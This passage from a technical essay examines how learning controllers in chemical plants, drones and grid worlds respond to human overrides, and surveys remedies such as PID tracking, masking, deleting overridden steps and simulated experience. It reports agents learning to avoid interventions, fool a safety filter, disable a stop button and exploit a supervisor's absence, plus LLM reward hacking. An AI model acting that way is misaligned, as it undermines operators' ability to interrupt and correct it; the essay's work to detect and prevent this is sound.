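Many plants would also have several learning controllers. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't naturally extend to that case, because a program can learn from other programs' interruptions as well as its own. For example, if operators often override the controller on one column, the controller on the next column will receive a different feed and may adapt to it.

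Finally, a controller ought to expect some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that people interrupt every night at 2:00 for an hour. Ideally, the program would get its work into a suitable state beforehand and not resist. A safely interruptible program acts as if the interruption won't happen, so it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem to future work and suggest it may need a completely different solution. Planned maintenance and shift handovers would pose the same problem in a plant.

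### Rewarding a controller for avoiding interventions

Some researchers, mostly in robotics, want programs to avoid interventions. It is often easier for a supervisor to stop a robot's bad movement than to write a reward function for a good one. The program receives −1 when the supervisor steps in and 0 otherwise, so it learns to keep interventions rare. The learning rules above would not prevent avoidance with a reward like this, because the reward directly trains the program to avoid interventions.

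*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that training a program to avoid interventions can go wrong even if the program succeeds at avoiding them. In one of the paper's simulations, the supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too quickly near the ground. A program trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. A column controller trained this way might likewise learn to run the column so gently that operators never needed to act, but the column would make very little product.

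Many policies avoid interventions, and most supervisors' interventions don't show which of those policies is best. If a supervisor stepped in at every departure from the ideal action, only the ideal policy would avoid intervention. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent accidents lets a large set of policies run uninterrupted, including many useless ones. Plant operators are probably closer to the second kind of supervisor, at least when the controller is running normally.

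Pronovost and colleagues propose a method that also penalises the program for departing from an existing policy. Their program landed the spacecraft, and its performance suffered less when the supervisor reacted late. Such delays make it harder to tell which action caused the intervention. A plant could use its conventional controller as the existing policy. But the supervisors in these experiments were programs with fixed rules, and the method has not been tried with people, who might change their behaviour as the controller changes.

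A program may also learn to fool whatever is supervising it. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues on reinforcement learning with human intervention, in which a learned filter blocked bad actions. The program learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

### Which kind of learner runs in plants

Many modern reinforcement learning programs use policy gradients, which change a policy directly by making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. On the column, the first push leads to an average total reward of 5 − 3p, compared with 4 for holding. If operators override more than a third of second pushes, a policy-gradient method will tend to make the first push less likely. Leike and colleagues list both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, while Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-gradient methods can easily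 be made safely interruptible.

Policy gradients can fail to maximise the reward they receive, because the usual formula assumes that the logged action came from the program's own policy. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in a case where this assumption is false. The program chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the more probability it gave an action, the less likely that action was to be executed. Evolution strategies exploited this by favouring the worst action, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle actions and earned the least, −0.54.

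Operators rarely do the opposite of what a controller proposes, so this exact failure is unlikely in a plant. But it shows that a policy-gradient controller whose log stores executed actions could behave unpredictably. If the controller receives no information about overrides, it can only log its own proposals. The formula's assumption then holds, and the controller is rewarded for making proposals that the operator doesn't override.

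Published accounts of plant controllers only partly show which class each belongs to. The ENEOS controller apparently learned only in a simulator without operators, so its learning rule hardly matters here. BCOOLER learned from the running plant, but it predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not value an override that came later.

HOFLON's critic learns from recorded returns, so if it were trained on the logs of an overridden controller, it would value the first push much as empirical Sarsa does. Freezing the critic after training would preserve that preference, even if the operators had since changed.

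*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a different choice in robotics. Its robot learns in the real world while other programs sometimes take control from it, and it trains on the records from those periods too, using an off-policy learning rule. As virtual Sarsa shows, calling a rule off-policy doesn't settle whether it ignores interventions. An engineer would have to check which next action the rule's target uses and which action the log stores. For a plant controller, that usually means reading a few lines of code, which is much easier than searching years of plant records for signs that the controller has been avoiding the day shift.

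## What a controller with memory keeps from an override, and how to test for it

The learning rule and the log determine how overrides affect a controller's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some controllers also carry memory from one step to the next, and an override can change that memory even after training has ended.

A controller with memory usually contains a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. At every step, the network calculates a new hidden state from the old one and the latest measurements, then uses it to choose an action. The network's weights can stay fixed while the hidden state changes. During an override, the network keeps updating the hidden state, but from measurements that result from the operator's actions.

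The simplest memory would be a single number, m, such as a running average of how far a column's temperature, y, is from normal:

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × y

Suppose the controller updates m every five minutes, and an operator keeps the column 4 degrees cooler than normal for an hour. Over that hour, m falls from 0 to about −2.9. If the temperature returns to normal when the operator hands back control, m will still be about −0.8 an hour later. A controller that adds steam when m is low will therefore propose more steam than it would have without the override, even though its weights and the present temperature are the same.

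The disturbance estimate in an MPC controller is also a memory, but an engineer decided what it would contain. A recurrent network learns what to keep during training, so we need experiments to find out how an override affects it.

### Simulated drones after a takeover

The most detailed experiments use simulated drones. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues at Cranfield University simulate a drone that must cross a 20-metre square without hitting any of ten other aircraft. Ten times a second, the policy chooses how sharply to turn. It receives only delayed and incomplete positions for the three nearest aircraft. It receives the direction of its destination for five steps at a time, with 40 steps between. A policy with no memory succeeded only about 10% of the time, even with three other aircraft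 instead of ten.

The team compared pairs of flights with the same starting positions and the same random traffic. In one flight, the policy steered throughout. In the other, a program acting as a supervisor took over at step 100 or 140 and handed back control 10 or 20 steps later. The team ran 500 pairs for each setting and left out those in which a drone crashed during the override or within 15 steps of the handback, because the supervisor might have caused those crashes.

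A mission counted as lost if the drone failed in the interrupted flight but succeeded in the matching uninterrupted flight. When the supervisor steered towards the nearest aircraft, 25% of missions were lost after a 10-step override and 30% after a 20-step one. About a fifth were also lost when the supervisor just kept the drone flying straight. The least harmful supervisor had perfect information about the traffic and steered towards the destination.

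One long override did more harm than several short ones. In a separate experiment, a single 20-step override caused 48% of missions to fail, while four 5-step overrides caused about 30% to fail. Three 10-step overrides caused about 35% to fail, even though they totaled 30 steps. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the policy partly recovers its memory when it steers between overrides.

These figures probably overstate the damage, because they count missions that an override ruined but not missions that it saved. Any change of course changes the traffic a drone encounters. If 75% of flights succeeded and an override only gave the drone a random new set of encounters, about 19% of missions (75% × 25%) would still count as lost. The figures alone therefore don't show that the override affected the drone's memory.

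### Evidence that the memory was altered

Conrad and colleagues examined the memory directly with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They scored each probe from 0, no better than guessing the average, to 1, a perfect estimate. In uninterrupted flights, the probes recovered the drone's position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest aircraft with a score of 0.72. They recovered the values of both quantities from 30 steps earlier less accurately, with scores of 0.55 to 0.64.

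Most of these scores were lower after an override. The difference was largest for past quantities, which the drone could not observe again, and for the policy's own next action. A lower score might mean only that the network had stored the same information differently. The team tried to correct for this, partly by fitting separate probes to the interrupted flights, but acknowledge that the information may not have been lost.

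The team then sorted the interrupted flights into four equal groups by how much the probe scores had dropped. The share of missions lost rose from 39% in the group with the smallest drop to 54% in the group with the largest. The relationship remained after they accounted for how far the override had moved the drone, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft. But this is a correlation, and unusually difficult traffic could both disrupt the memory and cause crashes.

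A transplant experiment gives stronger evidence that the memory matters. The team took drones from uninterrupted flights and, at the moment of handback, replaced their memories with those from the matching interrupted flights. The drones' positions and current observations stayed the same, yet collisions afterwards rose by 4.6%. Some of this increase may come from the transplant itself. The override had moved the other drone, so the transplanted memory described a drone in a slightly different place, and that mismatch could cause collisions even if the memory was undamaged.

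The effects also lasted longer in flight than when the team gave both networks identical observations after the handback. With identical observations, the two memories gradually became more alike. In flight, a drone with an altered memory steered differently and so received different observations, which altered its memory further. The same could happen on a distillation column, because a controller that proposes different steam flows will receive different temperature readings.

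### Informing the policy about overrides

Clearing the memory at handback made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

The policy performed better when its inputs included information about the override. Conrad and colleagues built three designs that each added the policy's last proposed action and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. One design fed all the inputs into a single memory, another kept a separate memory for the override information, and the third used the override information to adjust the other inputs before they entered the memory. The table gives the proportion of flights with each outcome.

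| Test | Standard memory | Designs with override information |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback, scheduled overrides | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Lost missions, scheduled overrides | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Lost missions, overrides more likely as aircraft get closer | 0.47 | 0.24–0.38 |
| Lost missions, human operator | 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

The standard policy had also experienced overrides in training, so familiarity with them doesn't explain the difference. Some of the improvement might come from better flying in general, since the new designs did at least as well as the standard one without interruptions. If an interruption only gave each flight a new random chance of success, a policy that succeeds on 75% of flights would lose 19% of missions that would otherwise have succeeded, while one that succeeds on 90% would lose 9%. The designs also didn't help equally in every test. When the supervisor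 always took over as soon as another aircraft came within two metres, the design with two memories lost about 47% of missions, hardly better than the standard policy, while the best design lost about 24%.

In the human trial, one operator took over once in each of 40 flights per design. Lost missions fell from about 26 of 40 to between 8 and 10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the operator chose when to step in and how to steer, so the overrides weren't the same for every design.

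In a plant, the signal that shows whether a loop is in automatic or manual mode could serve as the flag. Engineers would then have a good reason to give a learning controller an exact record of when people override it, and the controller would need that same record to learn to predict overrides.

### What the drones had no reason to learn

Conrad and colleagues probed the drones for positions, distances and actions, but not for anything about their supervisors, such as which one was in charge or when the next override would come.

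The training also gave the drones little reason to learn this. Up to half of the training flights included an override, which started at a random step between 20 and 200. The drone couldn't make an override less likely by flying differently. At most, it could prepare for one, for example by keeping its distance from other aircraft in case a hostile supervisor took over. It could still have used its memory to make a crude forecast, because no training flight had more than one override, so once the flag had switched on and off, it wouldn't switch on again during that flight.

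A cooking game shows why it matters whether a program can influence the other party. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to make soup with partners that were also programs. Some partners were faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving. The network could choose its partner's job, but it wasn't told the partner's speeds or rewarded for estimating them.

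Probes could still read a partner's speeds from the network's hidden state, and they became more accurate as the two worked together. The probes were much less accurate on a network that had trained with the same range of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, the trained network reassigned the jobs and made soup faster again. A controller with frozen weights might likewise adapt to the operator on duty if it had trained with different kinds of operator.

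Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained networks that couldn't observe their partner, only their own position, direction and what they were holding. These networks delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game with unfamiliar partners. A network that had trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and a network without memory delivered 1.08. A plant controller also observes its operators mostly through the effects of their actions. But a cooking partner acts constantly, while an operator may step in only a few times a month, so a controller would have far less to learn from.

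### How the drones' training rule could teach avoidance

Overrides that depend on what the controller does could have a very different effect under the same training rule. The drones learned with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to predict the total future reward. After each action, the program calculates an advantage, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

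Conrad and colleagues set the actor's advantage to zero during overrides, which they call masking, so that the actor gets no credit or blame for the supervisor's actions. They don't mask the critic, which trains on the rewards from the whole flight, so its predictions include the effects of overrides.

Overrides can also affect the advantages of earlier actions, because the program calculates all the advantages before masking any of them. Each advantage adds up the critic's prediction errors over the following steps, with each error counting 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% as much as the one before. An error ten steps later counts 54% as much as an immediate one, so if an override goes badly ten steps after the drone makes a turn, it lowers the turn's advantage.

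Leike and colleagues took care to avoid a similar effect when they tested Rainbow, an off-policy program. Rainbow normally learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps, but they limited it to one. They report that with three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky that makes later actions random.

In the two-step column example, a second push earns 3 unless the operator overrides it. If the override probability is p, the critic will learn that a hot column is worth 3 × (1 − p) to a controller that keeps pushing. So when p is above 1/3, the actor will learn to hold, as other policy-gradient programs do, even though masking removed every overridden action from the actor's own training.

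Masking would make a difference once the column was already hot. With the day shift from that example, a full push earns 1.2 on average, so the critic values the hot column at 1.2. The gentler push, which operators never override, earns 1.5. The 40% of full pushes that go through each have an advantage of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, and masking sets the advantage of the rest to zero, so the average is 0.72. The gentler push has an advantage of only 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the actor will favour the full push, although it earns less.

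This resembles the behaviour that Langlois and Everitt found in empirical Sarsa. Such a controller would learn to avoid situations in which operators step in, but not to make more acceptable proposals in those situations. With memory, it might avoid them only on shifts where operators had already overridden it several times. These predictions are inferences from the training rule, since Conrad and colleagues never trained a policy with overrides that depended on its behaviour.

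### Testing whether the memory forecasts overrides

An engineer could test whether a controller predicts its operators by checking whether its memory helps to forecast overrides. A probe that predicts overrides from the hidden state isn't enough evidence, because it could succeed just by detecting that the column is about to flood.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way around this. It trains one probe on a baseline, which is information already available, and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. The difference in performance measures what the hidden state adds. Comparing the hidden state alone with the baseline alone can be misleading, because a network may discard information it no longer needs. In the language model ELMo, for example, that simpler comparison suggested that information about words' parts of speech fell from 0.20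 to 0.16 bits between two layers, but when both probes included the baseline, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

For a distillation column, the baseline should include the present measurements, the alarms, the operators' limits and the controller's proposed action. Without the proposed action, the hidden state could improve the prediction just by revealing that action, which may be what the operator objects to. The baseline also needs recent measurements, because a column controller's hidden state might contain an earlier pressure spike that made operators wary, just as the drones' hidden state contained past positions. Both probes would predict whether a new override will start in the next half hour. Predicting whether an existing override will continue would be too easy if the controller receives a flag that one is active.

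Rare overrides would make this test difficult. The drones' standard policy had 64 numbers in its hidden state, and a probe with 64 extra inputs could easily find accidental patterns in 88 overrides a year. The engineer should therefore test the probes on shifts that weren't used to fit them. Repeating the test with an untrained network of the same design would also help, since even random weights can preserve some history. If the untrained network did equally well, the information probably didn't come from training.

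A positive result would show that the memory contains information about interventions that the baseline lacks. If the baseline covers the plant's physical state well, this would suggest operator prediction, but something unmeasured, such as the sound of a failing pump, could produce the same result. A positive result also wouldn't show that the controller uses the information. Mon-Williams and colleagues could still recover some information about partners from the network that had no influence over those partners. To test whether the controller uses the information, the engineer could alter the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on and check whether the proposed steam flow changes.

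A negative result wouldn't rule out operator prediction. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, and a controller could predict overrides from the clock without using its memory.

### Removing the operator in simulation

Engineers have to test a controller's behaviour to find out whether it steers around operators. They could run it in a simulator with a simulated operator, then remove the operator and see whether the controller's proposals change.

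The engineer can do this with a frozen controller, using matched runs like those in the drone study. If the controller has no sign that the operator is missing, its proposals will be identical in both runs until the first override. The later proposals matter more, because a controller with memory might start to push the column harder over several hours without an override. To rule out a reaction to the plant itself, the engineer should compare proposals made at the same temperatures, pressures and limits, and with a similar recent history. That may be difficult, because the operator's actions will have changed all of these.

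Removing the operator may also put the controller in an unfamiliar situation. *Parenting* (2019), which trains programs using human feedback, tested this on the absent-supervisor problem from Leike and colleagues. After training with the supervisor present, 96 of 100 programs still behaved optimally when the supervisor was gone. The other four ran into a wall. They hadn't learned to exploit the supervisor's absence, since nothing in the training signal depended on it. The change in what they observed was enough to disrupt them. A plant controller that behaves strangely without an operator may be disrupted in the same way.

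Good results can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' grids into text and gave them to language models without explaining the task. On the off-switch problem, a version of Qwen3 scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, slightly above the paper's estimated maximum of about 40. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked up the object.

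Çağatan and Zhao also found that all four of their models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. So a controller that behaves the same with and without an operator may still behave badly. It may also not have detected that the operator was gone.

An engineer could instead train one group of controllers with the simulated operator and another without. Langlois and Everitt say a learning method can be avoiding overrides only if the override rule affects the policy it produces. In the two-step example, Q-learning on executed actions would produce the same policy in both groups, but with empirical Sarsa, only the group trained with an operator would hold by day. Each group needs several training runs, because runs can differ by chance. A consistent difference would show that the operator affected what the controllers learned, though the reason might just be that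 the operator prevented floods those controllers would otherwise have experienced.

Both versions depend on how realistic the simulated operator is. If real operators react to a noise that the simulator leaves out, the test won't show how the controller responds to those reactions.

### Changing the staff but not the plant

A test in the real plant would compare the controller's proposals under different operators while the plant stays the same. Leike and colleagues suggest penalising a program during training for the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, meaning how many bits its actions reveal about whether a supervisor is there. The test could measure the same quantity for crews. The controller's actions reveal zero bits if they don't depend on the crew, and one bit if two crews work equally often and it always holds the steam steady with the strict crew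 and always pushes with the relaxed one.

Day and night shifts aren't a fair comparison by themselves, because the cooling water may be warmer by day or the feed may change overnight. A manager could separate the effect of the crew from the effect of the time of day by swapping the crews for a month. Suppose that before the swap, a strict crew worked days and the controller proposed less steam by day.

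| When the controller proposes less steam after the swap | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Still by day | It learned a timetable of overrides, or it is reacting to a physical difference between day and night |
| At night | Its memory reflects the crew on duty, or the crews run the rest of the plant differently |
| By day at first, then at night after retraining | Training adapted to the new pattern of overrides, or to other changes the crews made |

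The operators would have to keep their limits the same throughout. If the strict crew entered a limit of 10 tonnes and the relaxed crew entered 12, the controller would only be following instructions. The engineer should also compare whole shifts instead of individual steps, because one difficult night can affect more than a hundred proposals. If a controller's average proposal normally varies by about 0.3 tonnes from shift to shift, 30 shifts with each crew would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.15 tonnes.

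If the controller proposed less steam whenever the strict crew was on duty, this would show that its behaviour depends on the crew, but not that it chose the lower flow to avoid an override. The crew's earlier overrides may just have altered its memory, as happened with the drones.

To find out, the engineer could retrain the controller in the simulator with equally frequent overrides at random times, as in the drone study, so that being cautious would no longer prevent them. If the controller stopped being cautious, it had probably been cautious in order to avoid overrides. If it stayed cautious, the result would be harder to interpret. Random overrides wouldn't come at the right moments to prevent floods, and more floods could also make a controller cautious.

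## Ways to keep overrides out of what a controller learns

If tests like these showed that a controller holds back whenever the strict crew is on duty, the plant's engineers would want to correct this behavior without making it harder for operators to step in. Some measures for doing so are older than learning controllers, because ordinary feedback loops also go wrong when a person takes over.

### Keeping a feedback loop in step with the operator

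*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used PID. The integral part of a PID controller adds up past errors, so it is a simple memory. If it keeps adding while the controller's output has no effect on the valve, the total can become very large, which engineers call windup.

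For example, suppose a column needs 12 tonnes of steam an hour to stay at its setpoint, and settles 2 degrees cooler for every tonne it lacks. A controller with only proportional and integral parts calculates

steam = 0.25 × error + integral

where the error is the number of degrees below the setpoint. Every five minutes, the controller adds 0.05 × error to the integral. At the setpoint, the error is 0 and the integral is 12.

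Now an operator switches to manual and holds the steam at 10 tonnes, which leaves the column 4 degrees too cold. The integral grows by 0.2 tonnes every five minutes and reaches 14.4 after an hour. The proportional part adds another tonne, so the steam jumps from 10 to 15.4 tonnes when the operator switches back to automatic. If the operator had cut the steam to prevent flooding, exceeding the original 12 tonnes at that point would be dangerous. The integral can lose the extra 2.4 tonnes only if the column then runs too hot, for example by 4 degrees for an hour.

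The standard remedy is tracking, which continually pulls the controller's output towards the operator's setting during manual control. In Åström and Murray's version, the integral receives an extra correction proportional to the gap between the two. If that correction is half of the gap every five minutes, the column's controller settles where the two changes cancel:

0.05 × 4 + 0.5 × (10 − output) = 0

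The output is then 10.4 tonnes, however long the operator stays in manual.

| Time in manual | Steam at handback without tracking | Steam at handback with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14.2 tonnes | 10.4 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 15.4 tonnes | 10.4 tonnes |
| 2 hours | 17.8 tonnes | 10.4 tonnes |

Handing control back without a jump is called bumpless transfer, and suppliers build it into their products. MathWorks, which makes control-design software, describes a PID block that runs in a tracking mode while the plant is in manual. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a related protection, which freezes the integral whenever the controller's output reaches its upper or lower limit.

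With tracking, the loop retains very little of the override. The controller starts from roughly the operator's last setting, whether the override lasted ten minutes or ten hours. This prevents the kick at handback, but the setpoint hasn't changed, so the controller gradually raises the steam back to 12 tonnes, the level the operator rejected.

Tracking requires information about what the operator did. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* recommend measuring the valve's actual position and sending it to the controller, because an operator may have reset the valve by hand or its stem may have stuck. The controller then calculates each new position as a change from the measured one. Controllers that estimate the plant's state from a model also need the actuator's actual output. Åström and Murray explain that their estimates will be based on wrong information if they receive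 the commanded input when the actuator did something else.

An engineer could apply the same principle to a learned policy, so that it outputs a change relative to the measured steam flow instead of a new flow. After the override, it would start from the operator's 10 tonnes. But a recurrent policy's hidden state would still reflect an hour of readings under manual control, and that state has no single number that could be corrected the way tracking corrects the integral.

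### Pausing adaptation in manual mode

Tracking protects a controller's short-term memory but not its model of the plant, which an adaptive controller re-estimates while it runs. *On the Role of Filters in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1986) describes an inner loop that controls the plant and an outer loop that changes the inner loop's parameters. Engineers can stop the outer loop during an override and let it resume later.

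Wittenmark quotes Åström's advice: "Do not estimate unless the data is good." *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms* (Hägglund and Åström, 2000) describes functions in industrial controllers that allow adaptation only when the signals vary enough to be informative. It also proposes stopping adaptation when a signal has reached its limit and during the first phase of the response to a disturbance. An engineer could also use the loop's manual mark to stop adaptation.

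An operator who holds the steam at 10 tonnes for an hour gives the controller no information about what 12 tonnes would do. Continuing to adapt could also make the model worse. Wittenmark explains that when the real process is more complex than the model, the estimate depends on the inputs the plant received while the data were collected. A controller that adapted through long manual periods could therefore end up with a model that suits manual operation.

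A rule that stops adaptation in every manual period would waste some very good data, such as records of steam moves unrelated to the temperature. It would also exclude much of the data from disturbances, because operators are more likely to take over then. And it would not exclude everything related to the override, because the disturbance that prompted it may have started before the manual period and may continue after it.

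### Deleting overridden steps

The simplest measure for a controller that learns from a log is to record the executed action. This keeps many effects of overrides out of learned plant models and Q-learning, but it also adds examples of operators' actions to the log. HOFLON penalises unfamiliar actions, so it would become more likely to copy the operators' actions.

Deleting the overridden steps removes these examples, but it can introduce a new bias. Suppose a controller proposes 12 tonnes of steam 100 times, and that amount causes flooding 30% of the time. The operator, judging only by the measurements and the proposal, overrides half of the proposals before anything happens. Deletion then leaves 50 steps with about 15 floods, so the estimate is still 30% and deletion adds no bias in this case.

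Now suppose the operator waits to see what happens and takes over in 24 of the 30 floods. If the log marks each of those five-minute steps as overridden, deleting those steps leaves 76 steps with 6 floods, and the estimated risk falls to 7.9%. The appendix to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which deleting every step that leads to a certain state makes that state appear unreachable.

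So an engineer should delete steps where an operator replaced the proposed action, and keep those where the operator only reacted to the result. With five-minute steps, this is hard because an operator may do both within one step. The log would need to include the time of the takeover so that the engineer could keep the record of what happened before it. Deletion also doesn't solve the problem of the failing pump that only the operator can hear.

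### When a neighbouring controller is overridden

A controller can also learn from overrides that happen elsewhere in the plant. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car gains more reward from arriving quickly than it loses by following too closely, so it learns to stay close, which deters Adam from braking even though he still can.

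Something similar could happen with two columns in series. Suppose operators often cut the steam to the first column, but not when the second is close to flooding, because the resulting change in its feed might make it flood. If these cuts reduce the second controller's reward, it could learn to run its column close to flooding, even if its own log contains no overrides.

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility with one that doesn't mention an optimal policy, because the best policy for one controller depends on what the others do. Their definition has two conditions, which must hold for any pattern of interruptions:

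1. There is a schedule on which interruptions take effect more and more reliably, approaching every time, while the controllers still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current value estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update doesn't depend on how often interruptions take effect.

Dynamic safe interruptibility concerns what a controller learns from each step, not how often each kind of step occurs. So if several stable combinations of behaviour are possible, interruptions may still push the controllers towards one of them.

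Whether a group of controllers meets the definition depends on what each one observes. Suppose the second column's controller can push, which earns 3 if the first column is running normally but only 1 if an operator has cut the first column's steam. Holding steady always earns 2.5. If the operator cuts the steam 40% of the time, pushing earns an average of

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

A controller that observes only its own actions will learn to hold, even though pushing would be better if the overrides stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such controllers, called independent learners, don't meet the definition even with Q-learning.

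Joint action learners observe what every controller's equipment actually did. The second controller would then have separate estimates for pushing with and without the steam cut, and overrides would change only how often it updated each one. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners meet the definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if, given the state, the joint action and the value estimates, neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on the interruption rate. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. The drawback is the number of estimates, since ten controllers with five settings each would need 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, for every state.

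Independent learners can meet the definition if they all discard every step in which any controller in the system was interrupted. After each step, every controller receives a signal showing whether this happened. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding these steps works with a neutral rule and enough exploration, provided that interruptions don't depend on the result of the step. In the example, the second controller would learn from the remaining steps that pushing earns 3. It would then push and earn 2.2 on average while the overrides continued, instead of the 2.5 it could have earned by holding.

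Deleting every step in which any loop was overridden would discard a lot of data in a large plant. If each of 50 loops is overridden 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of steps contain an override. The share would be smaller if overrides tended to coincide. An engineer could discard less data by deleting only steps in which a connected loop was overridden, but would have to know which loops affect each other.

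Delays are another problem. If the feed takes an hour to travel from the first column to the second, the effect of an override reaches the second column long after the signal has switched off. The proof assumes that each controller observes the full state, which here would have to include the liquid in the pipe. To stop neural networks from overfitting to the states that interruptions lead to, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest training them more often on data from long after the last interruption. This would also reduce the effect of delays.

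The exploration condition is even harder to meet with several controllers than with one. The proof covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every controller at every step, so it relies on steps in which all the controllers explore and all the interruptions fail. At the highest rates El Mhamdi and colleagues' logarithmic schedules allow, by the end of the first year two controllers acting every five minutes would have about six such steps a year, and three controllers would have about one every 23 years. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would interrupt far less, which would allow a faster schedule.

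These results also assume that the controllers' sensors work. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) considers what happens when errors or attacks corrupt a program's observations and operators can't interrupt it in every state. A program that always takes the action it rates highest could mistake a dangerous state for a safe one and get stuck there, where operators can't interrupt it. The paper's solution is to keep the program's actions permanently somewhat random, while ruling out actions that are never acceptable. This gives the program a chance to escape but reduces its reward.

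### Simulated experience during an override

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the program. When a person presses the stop button, the software disconnects the program from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same task. The person moves the real robot while the program keeps acting and earning reward in the simulation.

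Simpler measures can fail. Switching off learning when an operator presses the button may amount to ending the episode, which still leaves the program with less total reward. Hiding the button doesn't help if the program can learn by trial and error that locking a door leads to longer episodes. Compensating the program for the reward it loses requires giving it exactly the right amount in exactly the right states.

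The software returns the program from the simulation to the real robot in two stages. After the person releases the button, the software copies the program. The copy controls the real robot but doesn't learn, while the original continues to learn in the simulation. Once the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the program has ever received, the software ends the simulation and gives the robot the original's updated value estimates. The program therefore never records the robot's trip back to work as lost reward.

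Riedl and Harrison tested this on a small grid with Q-learning. The program earned 10 points for every step on a goal cell and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button, which moved the program away from the goal. The program could disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Total reward in a trial | Does the program disable the button? |
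|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with the two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The 9,967 points in the fourth row include reward from the simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps away from the goal, so scored by its true position, it would have earned only about 7,100. The two-stage return also mattered more than the table shows. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the program with an immediate return always disabled the button, but the one with a two-stage return still didn't. They have no proof that the method works in general, and their simulation was a perfect copy of a very simple world.

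A plant would be much harder to copy, because its real state changes during the override. Suppose an operator holds the steam at 10 tonnes for an hour while a new feed arrives. The simulated column would still be running on 12 tonnes and the old feed. When the simulation ended, the controller would switch from a simulated column at its setpoint to a real one that might behave quite differently. Riedl and Harrison argue that a program that responds only to its present state can handle such a jump. A controller with memory would still hold an hour of simulated history.

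The condition for ending the simulation could also leave the controller learning from it for months. BCOOLER's reward was the negative of its energy use, so its best reward ever might come from a cold January night. After an override in July, the real plant might not match that reward until winter. Engineers could instead compare the reward with the normal reward for the weather and load, but they would need a reliable estimate of it.

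Small errors in the simulator matter too. Riedl and Harrison warn that a program may learn to avoid interruptions if the simulated task is harder than the real one, and to seek them if the simulated task is easier. Suppose a controller earns 2 points per step on the real column and 2.1 in the simulator. It would then earn an extra 1.2 points during an hour-long override of 12 steps, and might learn to run the column close to flooding so that operators take over. Engineers could try to make the simulator more accurate by fitting it to plant records, but it might then reflect the operators' behaviour as well as the column's.

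### Ignoring rewards that come through the operator

Another approach is to let the controller observe overrides but change how it calculates the value of its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A program then chooses the action with the highest value of

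U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the expected total reward, a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed after the default. The program therefore gets no credit for any reward it obtains by changing the delicate part.

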